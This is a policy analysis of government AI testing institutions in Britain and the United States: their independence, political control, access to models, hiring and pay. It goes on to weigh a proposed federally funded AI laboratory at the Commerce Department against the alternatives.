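Most AISI staff are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code's duties of integrity and impartiality apply to them. They may also need permission to take certain jobs after they leave, and the government can attach conditions such as a waiting period. The rules on later jobs were written with retired generals and procurement officials in mind. AISI does not appear to have published its own rules on whether a recruit from an AI company may test that company's models, or on how to handle secondees, who keep their jobs elsewhere.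 American FFRDCs work under explicit rules on such conflicts.

The government depends on the same companies in other ways. The October 2026 package that gave AISI more money also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive £100 million in public funding and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. Nothing suggests that this has influenced AISI's tests, but a ministry would now have more to lose by publishing an embarrassing finding about either company.

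### Political control

CAISSI shows how vulnerable an institute can be when it exists at the discretion of the executive. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They were to report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, probably around the time the department fired the first director of the year.

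In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, said that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why.

Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps money. Both could happen. An institute that advises the president privately may have more influence on a particular decision than one that publishes reports that officials don't read. But outsiders can't check private advice, and the centre's scientists can't build a reputation on it. Publishing is one of the few things a government laboratory can offer scientists that many companies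 restrict, so the halt in publishing probably makes recruitment harder too.

CAISI may still be testing models despite the silence. It has a role in the administration's system for testing models before release, which is voluntary for developers under a 2026 executive order. The public doesn't know how much testing it can do with its present staff.

AISI has had a much easier time. A Conservative government founded it, and a Labour government kept it and gave it its present name. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science ministry that had housed it and moved it to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a think tank in London, called the break-up a mistake, mainly because three departments now have to work out who does what. The move brought AISI direct access to the prime minister and,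 three months later, more money. But Burnham made the change by announcement, and a less friendly prime minister could move or close the institute the same way.

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned Burnham in a letter, published the next day, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed that on the current course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to ...", but stressed that they were highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), current safety methods had "significant limitations", and there was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

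On 30 November, Burnham read from the letter before a committee of senior MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He then set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He wants them to shape an agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

The letter is the clearest example so far of a government AI institute doing what it was created for. Government scientists gave the head of government a frank, signed technical judgement, and the public could read it within a day. It is weaker evidence that AISI is independent, because it arrived the day before a speech that Burnham had been preparing with considerable advice, and it supported what he wanted to say. A better test would be a letter that contradicted government policy, for example by finding that a model ministers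 wanted hospitals to use was unsafe.

Parliament has found AISI harder to reach. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet, and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. He wrote in his letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that this was not how the committee expected public institutions to behave. The cause may have been an administrative failure during a reorganisation. But a small institute that answers to a minister has little need to build relationships with anyone else, though it may want support in Parliament if a later minister loses interest.

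### Access to models and the legal footing

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on the goodwill of developers and, as events in September 2026 showed, of the American government. That month the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI got its access back after 17 days. The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

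By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, after work with the developers and the American government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The interruption lasted only seventeen days, but that could be most of the time between a developer finishing a model and releasing it. Early access is also one of the main things AISI offers recruits, so the institute could have lost staff if the interruption had lasted longer.

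The argument about AISI's legal footing combines two separate proposals. One would establish the institute in statute, so that a minister could not close or move it without Parliament, and the other would give it powers over companies. Ministers were asked about both in 2025 and committed to neither. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that in July Feryal Clark, a technology minister, was asked about statutory powers and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. It also records that Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer in October to a question on binding regulatory functions.

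The government's language has since changed a little. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Under Burnham's third principle, independent experts would check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. Neither Narayan's promise nor this principle amounts to a bill on AISI.

The case for compulsory access is that tests companies can decline give the least information about the companies that most need testing. Burnham's questioners also brought up what happens to the results. Byrne told him that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

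The case against compulsion is partly practical. Developers now volunteer information that they might share only through lawyers if AISI could punish them, a worry that has also shaped the German debate. Most leading developers are American, so a British law could restrict what they sell in Britain but could hardly force them to give AISI an unreleased model against their own government's wishes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that compulsion would need legislation, and suggest instead that AISI depend less on early access by helping to set standards for private British testing firms and doing more research on verifying claims about AI systems. This work would be a sensible supplement to early access, but as a replacement it would leave the government knowing less about the newest models, which the institute was set up mainly to understand.

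A statute that protected only the institute's existence would avoid most of these objections. It could set AISI's purpose in law, require it to publish an annual report and let its directors give evidence to Parliament directly. It would not address access, and a minister could still cut the budget.

In 2024 Congress considered two bills that would have written a centre at NIST into law, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Both passed committee with bipartisan support, but neither became law before that Congress ended. A law could have given the centre a stable name and duties, and a requirement to publish would have made the 2026 halt harder to carry out quietly. Such a law might not have saved either director's job, because the administration would still have chosen who ran the centre.

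### What the Energy Department's laboratories test

The nuclear weapons laboratories already do some of the testing that neither institute could do alone. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know which of the model's answers are right. Much of that knowledge is classified, so an AI company's staff generally can't judge the answers, and the people who can are not allowed to explain their judgement to the company.

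Anthropic and NNSA found a way around this. From April 2024, NNSA's experts tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could use without seeing the classified information behind them. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. In August 2025 it reported that the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. Those tests used artificial conversations, which are probably easier to sort than questions from a weapons builder trying to avoid detection.

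The laboratories also work for the rest of the government. In November 2024 the American AI institute set up a task force on national security testing with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Ten of the Energy Department's laboratories took part. The task force gave a small institute access to weapons scientists, biologists and staff with security clearances whom it could not have afforded to hire. In return, the laboratories reached AI developers through a civilian agency that companies already trusted.

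Los Alamos has also worked directly with OpenAI. In July 2024 they announced a study of how well a model could help people carry out biology experiments in a real laboratory. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories to use in their research. A laboratory that relies on a company's product for its work is in a slightly awkward position to judge that product, though less so than one that needs the company's money.

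In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would give the Energy Department a much larger role. It would require developers of the most advanced AI models to submit them to a testing programme at the department before release.

The laboratories avoid some of the two institutes' weaknesses. Contractors employ their scientists, so the federal pay ceiling does not limit salaries, and most posts are not tied to a two-year exception. A president also can't fire a laboratory scientist as easily as a CAISSI director. But the department decides what the laboratories work on and who sees the results. Most of their testing of AI models on nuclear questions is secret, for good reasons, so outsiders can check it even less than they can check CAISSI's. The laboratories also have a hiring advantage only for some kinds of expert. AI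 companies seldom try to hire people who can recognise a dangerous answer about plutonium, but the laboratories compete with those companies, as AISI and CAISSI do, for people who understand how the models work.

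## The case for a federally funded AI laboratory

In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department have a contractor-run laboratory like the Energy Department's. It would be a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), probably run by a university or nonprofit.

The Federation argues that Commerce needs lasting expertise in frontier AI and that civil-service rules keep it from employing enough experts. It says an FFRDC could hire them, would be independent of AI companies, and would do work that no existing body can do. The argument is fairly good on hiring and independence, but weaker on whether existing bodies could do the work and whether Commerce could supervise the laboratory.

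### What the laboratory would do

The Commerce Department has a role in nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the laboratory would help with the most technical ones. Its staff would develop tests that predict how well AI models do real tasks, and help turn those tests into standards that American negotiators could promote abroad. They would look for security problems in American and foreign models, such as hidden backdoors, leaks of sensitive data and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. They would also advise on whether a model or chip is powerful enough to need export controls.

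The laboratory's researchers would mostly experiment on models that others had already trained, and perhaps train small ones themselves. They would not build models to rival the industry's, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

The Federation describes a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. That is about the size of Commerce's only existing FFRDC, which works on cybersecurity. The full laboratory would take on every task. For comparison, the Federation cites the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department with about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

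The institute is a good guide to the size of the full laboratory, but its budget probably understates what the laboratory would cost. That budget comes to about $186,000 per employee, including computers, buildings and administration, which is less than the top civil-service salary alone. A laboratory that paid AI researchers close to the market rate could not employ 700 people on the same budget.

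### How an agency creates an FFRDC

Commerce could start under existing rules, but Congress would have to provide the money. The main requirements are in *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general buying rules. The agency must establish that existing sources cannot meet its needs, make sure it can judge the centre's work, set controls to keep costs reasonable, and notify the White House science office.

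According to SamSearch's plain-English guide *FAR 35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC* (2026), the agency must also define the centre's mission clearly enough to separate its work from that of other contractors. It must give the centre reasonably steady support and keep it out of manufacturing, and the head of the agency must approve the plan. A 2025 overhaul of the regulation moved these requirements to section 35.404, according to a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

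The agency publishes at least three notices over 90 days, describing the planned centre and asking for comments. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, reviews the plan. The agency then needs an operator, a contract and a sponsoring agreement. Before each renewal, the agency reviews whether it still needs the centre, what the alternatives are, and whether the centre's staff are still objective, quick to respond and up to date in their field.

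The Department of Commerce's most recent federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is the National Cybersecurity FFRDC. The department published the first notice on 22 April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE, a nonprofit, on 24 September 2014, about 17 months later. The notices account for only three of those months, so other steps must have taken most of the time. The Department of Homeland Security announced plans for an FFRDC in April 2008 and chose MITRE to run it in 2009. MITRE already ran other FFRDCs, so a new operator might need longer.

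Seventeen months is a long time in AI, and the operator could hire few researchers until it had the contract. The Federation suggests starting with the prototype because it could show results sooner. The prototype would take less time to staff, but it would need the same notices, review and agreement as the full laboratory.

### Whether the experts should work for Commerce

The government needs people who understand frontier models. An official deciding whether to restrict exports of a chip has to know what a company could train on it, and many of the people who know best work for firms that make or buy such chips. A few advisers who left the industry two years ago would be of limited use, because the models they worked on are out of date.

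It is less clear that most of these experts should work for Commerce. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models have advanced cyber abilities. Commerce is one of several bodies that the responsible departments must consult.

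In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice-president and the treasury secretary among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Commerce still needs experts for standards and export controls, but a laboratory designed around the Action Plan could end up with a sponsor that had lost much of the work on frontier models.

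Dependence on one sponsor is a general weakness of FFRDCs. Their number fell from 74 in fiscal 1969 to 34 in fiscal 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the status does not guarantee survival. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration already sponsor one FFRDC together. If Commerce, Energy and Defense jointly sponsored the AI laboratory, it could survive one of them losing interest, although they would probably take longer to agree on its priorities.

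### The pay gap with AI companies

New PhDs at AI companies frequently receive twice the federal pay cap in total compensation, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to the Federation. The 2026 cap is $197,200, so that means about $394,000 for a new PhD and at least $986,000 for a senior researcher.

These figures don't prove that civil-service rules are the main obstacle, since AISI has hired well at similar salaries and CAISI's small budget probably limits it more than the salary ceiling does.

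Congress can also change the rules for one organisation without creating an FFRDC, as it has done for NIST. A House bill to write CAISSI into law would let it hire a limited number of "critical technical experts", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. The pay ceiling matters less than it otherwise would because the centre lacks the money to grow.

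An FFRDC would avoid the federal pay ceiling, but the government would still limit how much of each employee's pay it reimburses. That limit, $487,000 before indexing, is enough to match what many AI companies pay new PhDs. It would not cover pay of $986,000 unless the agency made one of the narrow exceptions the law allows for specialists.

The Federation expects research freedom to make up for lower pay. Companies often stop researchers from publishing or pursuing basic questions, and the Federation reports that many top industry researchers have sought university posts at drastically lower salaries. Its expectation is plausible, since AISI and the Energy Department's laboratories attract people in the same way. But the Federation doesn't say how many researchers have made the move, and universities can also offer tenure and graduate students.

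Some of the laboratory's work would reduce that freedom. Researchers could publish a better way to measure models, but they usually could not disclose the weaknesses of an unreleased model or their advice on a pending export control. Urgent tests would also interrupt longer projects. The laboratory could reserve a share of its budget for research that staff propose, as the Energy Department's laboratories do through LDRD, but the sponsor would have to avoid taking that money back whenever it wanted more tests.

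Some leading researchers also own shares in private AI companies, which the Federation mentions as an obstacle to government employment. The laboratory would face the same obstacle if it asked them to test their former employer's models. The easiest people to recruit would probably be researchers a few years past their PhDs, who have smaller shareholdings and whom the laboratory could pay close to their market salary.

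### What different budgets would buy

The number of researchers a laboratory could employ depends on what it pays them and how much computing it needs. If benefits, offices and administrative support cost $100,000 a year per researcher, a researcher paid at the federal pay ceiling would cost about $300,000 a year. At AI-company pay, a new PhD would cost about $500,000 and a senior researcher about $1.1 million.

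*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo on enlarging CAISI, cites an estimate that evaluating frontier models would take a cluster of 128 to 512 chips. If renting an advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour, running one all year costs $26,280, and the cluster would cost $3.4 million to $13.5 million a year.

The table shows how many researchers each budget could employ before and after paying for computing. The computing cost is that of the smaller cluster for the two smallest budgets and the larger cluster for the rest.

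| Yearly budget | At $300,000 each | At $500,000 each | At $1.1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, CAISSI's allocation | 33, then 22 | 20, then 13 | 9, then 6 |
| $20 million, in the House bill | 66, then 55 | 40, then 33 | 18, then 15 |
| $67 million, low estimate for an enlarged centre | 223, then 178 | 134, then 107 | 60, then 48 |
| $130 million, the Software Engineering Institute's budget | 433, then 388 | 260, then 233 | 118, then 105 |
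| $155 million, high estimate for an enlarged centre | 516, then 471 | 310, then 283 | 140, then 128 |

Computing takes a third of CAISSI's budget but only about a tenth of the Software Engineering Institute's. Pay matters much more in a large laboratory. A laboratory with $130 million would employ 155 fewer researchers if the cost of each rose from $300,000 to $500,000.

The real numbers would be lower, because the calculation leaves out most security staff, policy experts and secure buildings. In its memo, the Federation estimates that an enlarged CAISSI would have 80 to 150 technical staff and spend $67–155 million a year, or $840,000 to $1.03 million per technical employee. It estimates that setting up the centre would cost another $155–275 million. With a few tens of millions of dollars, the prototype laboratory might therefore employ only 30 or 40 technical people. That could still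 double the government's testing team, depending on the size of CAISSI's current staff.

### Independence from companies and from Commerce

The FFRDC rules on conflicts of interest would apply to the laboratory. Since its sponsor would pay for nearly all its work, it would not need money from the developers whose models it tested. This would separate the laboratory from developers more clearly than in Britain, where OpenAI and Anthropic are giving the government credits for a new AI biosecurity laboratory.

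Trade groups for government contractors have long argued that private firms could do much of what FFRDCs do, and that the lack of competition costs taxpayers money. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders, largely agreed in 2016 that firms had the skills to do the work. But it said that avoiding conflicts of interest and handling companies' confidential information were sound reasons to use an FFRDC, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both reasons apply unusually well to testing unreleased AI models from competing developers.

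The operator might be less independent than the laboratory. A university may receive large research grants from an AI company, and a nonprofit that already tests models may depend on developers for access to them. Commerce would have to require the operator to keep these dealings separate from the laboratory, and have an outside party check the separation. Britain failed to arrange such a check for QinetiQ's firewalls.

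Commerce itself is a greater threat to the laboratory's independence, because it promotes exports of American AI. The Federation even lists support for exports among the laboratory's tasks. Honest tests might help exports in the long run, since foreign buyers have more reason to trust a tested product. But a report of a serious fault in an American model would be very unwelcome during a trade negotiation.

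Employing researchers through a contractor would protect their jobs better than CAISSI protects those of its directors, but it would not stop Commerce from rejecting a study or keeping the results private. The sponsoring agreement could give researchers the right to publish after a fixed delay, except where the results were classified or contained company secrets. Without that right, the laboratory could go silent, as CAISSI did in 2026, and it would lose one of its main attractions for recruits.

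### Whether Commerce could judge its contractor

The Federation expects CAISSI to judge the laboratory's work. But CAISSI has no permanent director and would be supervising a laboratory with up to thirteen times its budget. ABC News also reports that some of CAISSI's staff have left.

The laboratory could make this worse by hiring CAISSI's best people, since it could pay them more for similar work. Commerce would then depend on its contractor to judge the contractor's own work. Britain's defence ministry got into a similar position when it relied on staff from the Atomic Weapons Establishment for nuclear expertise.

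Commerce also has little experience sponsoring FFRDCs. According to the Congressional Research Service, it spent $25.1 million on FFRDC research in fiscal 2020, or 1.5% of its research budget, compared with 65.1% at the Energy Department. The full laboratory would cost about five times what Commerce spent on FFRDC research that year.

The Federation recommends frequent exchanges of staff between CAISSI and the laboratory. These would help a small office keep up, but laboratory staff working at CAISSI would have to be kept from evaluating their own employer. The Federation also cites experts who recommend letting the laboratory choose its own methods, which requires a sponsor that can recognise poor research. A sponsor without that skill tends to check paperwork instead, as the Energy Department did. CAISSI would therefore need a larger budget before Commerce could responsibly sponsor the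 full laboratory.

### Whether an existing body could do the work

The rules require Commerce to show that existing sources can't meet its need, and the Federation argues this mainly by pointing out that other institutions have different missions. The Software Engineering Institute has a lot of AI expertise, but it works on new capabilities for the Defense Department. Commerce's own FFRDC works on cybersecurity, and Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley use AI mostly to speed up science. AI companies study some of the same questions, but the government needs experts who act in the public interest.

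No existing organisation has been given the whole job, but one might be able to do it. The rules on creating an FFRDC also cover changing the "basic purpose and mission" of an existing one. Commerce could add AI evaluation to the work of its cybersecurity centre, and MITRE, which runs it, could start hiring within an existing organisation. The department would have to publish the same notices and pass the same tests as for a new centre, so the saving might be modest. But it should have to explain why this wouldn't work before creating something new.

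The Federation of American Scientists has also weakened its own case for a new laboratory. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, which it published in October 2026, proposes using four existing FFRDCs to help check how the government assesses frontier models. Two of them are the Software Engineering Institute and a centre that MITRE runs. The proposal covers only cyber abilities, and a new laboratory would do much more. Still, if these centres can assess the most advanced models for one kind of danger, their sponsors could probably pay them to study others.

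Responsibility for AI is already scattered within the Commerce Department. NIST has separate centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). The department's National AI Center plans to work with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, to evaluate AI products for government use (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). Both efforts would compete with the proposed laboratory for money and the same few experts, though neither duplicates it.

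The overlap with CAISSI is larger, since both would evaluate frontier models and find security problems. The Federation proposes that CAISSI coordinate standards and policy inside the government while the laboratory does most of the research. This makes sense only if CAISSI keeps doing some testing of its own, so that its staff can still judge the laboratory's tests.

### Access to models and computing

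Researchers would be of little use without models to test, however many the laboratory hired. FFRDC status would not entitle it to developers' unreleased models. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out any requirement for a licence or for approval before release.

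The scheme is only partly voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards with Trump in September 2026. Neither the suspension nor the standards give a laboratory at the Commerce Department a right to see models.

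CAISI's predecessor had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. A new laboratory would need developers to give similar access to a contractor's employees. They might agree, because an FFRDC can't use their secrets to compete for federal research contracts. But the negotiation would add to the roughly 17 months it takes to create the laboratory.

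Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy of it. Holding them makes a laboratory a target for foreign spies. The Federation's memo on enlarging CAISSI proposes a small computing facility, cut off from outside networks, that could withstand attacks by hostile states. It finds neither existing data centres nor AI companies secure enough, and it warns that building such a facility takes a long time. Getting the chips would be easier, since the cluster would need far fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models.

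Commerce would also need help with tests that involve secret information, such as those on nuclear weapons. For work it can't originate itself, it would have to borrow secure rooms and computers from the Energy or Defense Department, according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the memo by the think tank IAPS. An FFRDC at Commerce would probably have to do the same, but it could begin with models whose weights are public, including many Chinese ones, because testing those requires no one's permission.

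### Enlarging CAISSI instead

The Federation's memo on CAISSI proposes a larger centre within the government, costing $67–155 million a year. Its staff would test models, research ways to make AI more reliable, and warn the president directly in an emergency. To recruit and keep them, the centre would use direct hiring, exemptions from ordinary competitive hiring, higher pay scales for specialists, and retention bonuses. Congress would authorise it for five years, and GAO would review it after three.

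Expanding CAISSI would be quicker to begin than a new FFRDC, because the centre could start hiring as soon as it had the money. The experts would work for the government, so it would have no contractor to supervise. But even the higher federal pay scales are far below what AI companies pay, and the centre would remain exposed to pressure from the president. Reaching full capacity would take more than 18 months, mainly because of the secure computing it needs. The early 2027 date hoped for in the memo now looks impossible on CAISSI's present budget.

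The House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill in June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until he had a clearer idea of how much the centre needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wants more than $20 million. A budget of $100 million would fall within the memo's range and exceed AISI's current budget.

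The bill's main advantage over the proposal for an FFRDC is its backing from both parties. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. The request may be partly self-interested, since companies would generally prefer one federal tester to many state regulators. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broader bill that would support the centre and override many state AI laws. That could gain the centre support from industry but lose it support from politicians who want the state laws.

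In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more ambitious bill. It would ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). A separate department would give AI experts a sponsor with no duty to promote exports, but Congress is unlikely to accept the ban and the pause soon. None of these bills seems to include an AI FFRDC.

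### Existing FFRDCs as outside assessors

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers. The White House said in August that the scheme was ready, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The scheme was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

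Liu objects that NSA helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and then decides which models cross it, so no outsider has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. She proposes that the Defense Department name qualified FFRDCs as outside assessors, while NSA and the other agencies would still make the final decision. She compares this to FedRAMP, the programme under which the government approves cloud services. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

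This is probably the fastest of the alternatives, because the centres already have contracts, cleared staff and secure buildings. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order leaves unclear who will do the technical work and provides no new money, a gap this option would also address. Liu accepts that using assessors would take time and resources, but considers this manageable. It could be less manageable if the assessors had to finish within the 30 days of access that developers offer.

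The assessors would be independent of developers but not of the government. All four centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes NSA, so checking NSA's judgement would mean criticising their own customer, in secret. They could still usefully catch technical errors. Commerce could commission similar work for its own needs, but a centre whose main customer is the Defense Department would probably do Commerce's work last when it was busy.

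### The Energy Department's laboratories and a foundation

The Energy Department's laboratories already offer contractor pay and have classified computers and experience testing AI models for nuclear dangers. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president also directed the energy secretary, along with defence and intelligence officials, to work with industry on securing advanced AI, which could include joint testing. If the priority is weapons-related testing, expanding these laboratories' work makes more sense than building a new laboratory.

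The national laboratories' growing ties to the AI industry are a concern. Companies contribute to the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme for AI in scientific research, in the hope of later revenue (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). Argonne wants to build a centre with 100,000 advanced chips, mostly with private money and with the chipmaker NVIDIA as its main partner (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). That is about 200 times the number of chips in the larger evaluation cluster, so a small share of them could meet a testing laboratory's needs for less sensitive work. But the department would be testing products from an industry whose investment it was seeking, which would make the results harder to trust.

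A NIST foundation would be a smaller addition. Congress would authorise a nonprofit, like the one that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to raise private money and run fellowships. The Federation thinks the foundation could strengthen CAISSI's links with outsiders but could not provide technical work on the scale Commerce needs. A fellowship could bring in a researcher for a year or two without using up a federal post, but it would not build permanent expertise. The foundation would also need strict rules on donors, because AI companies have the money to fund fellowships and the most to gain from lenient testers.
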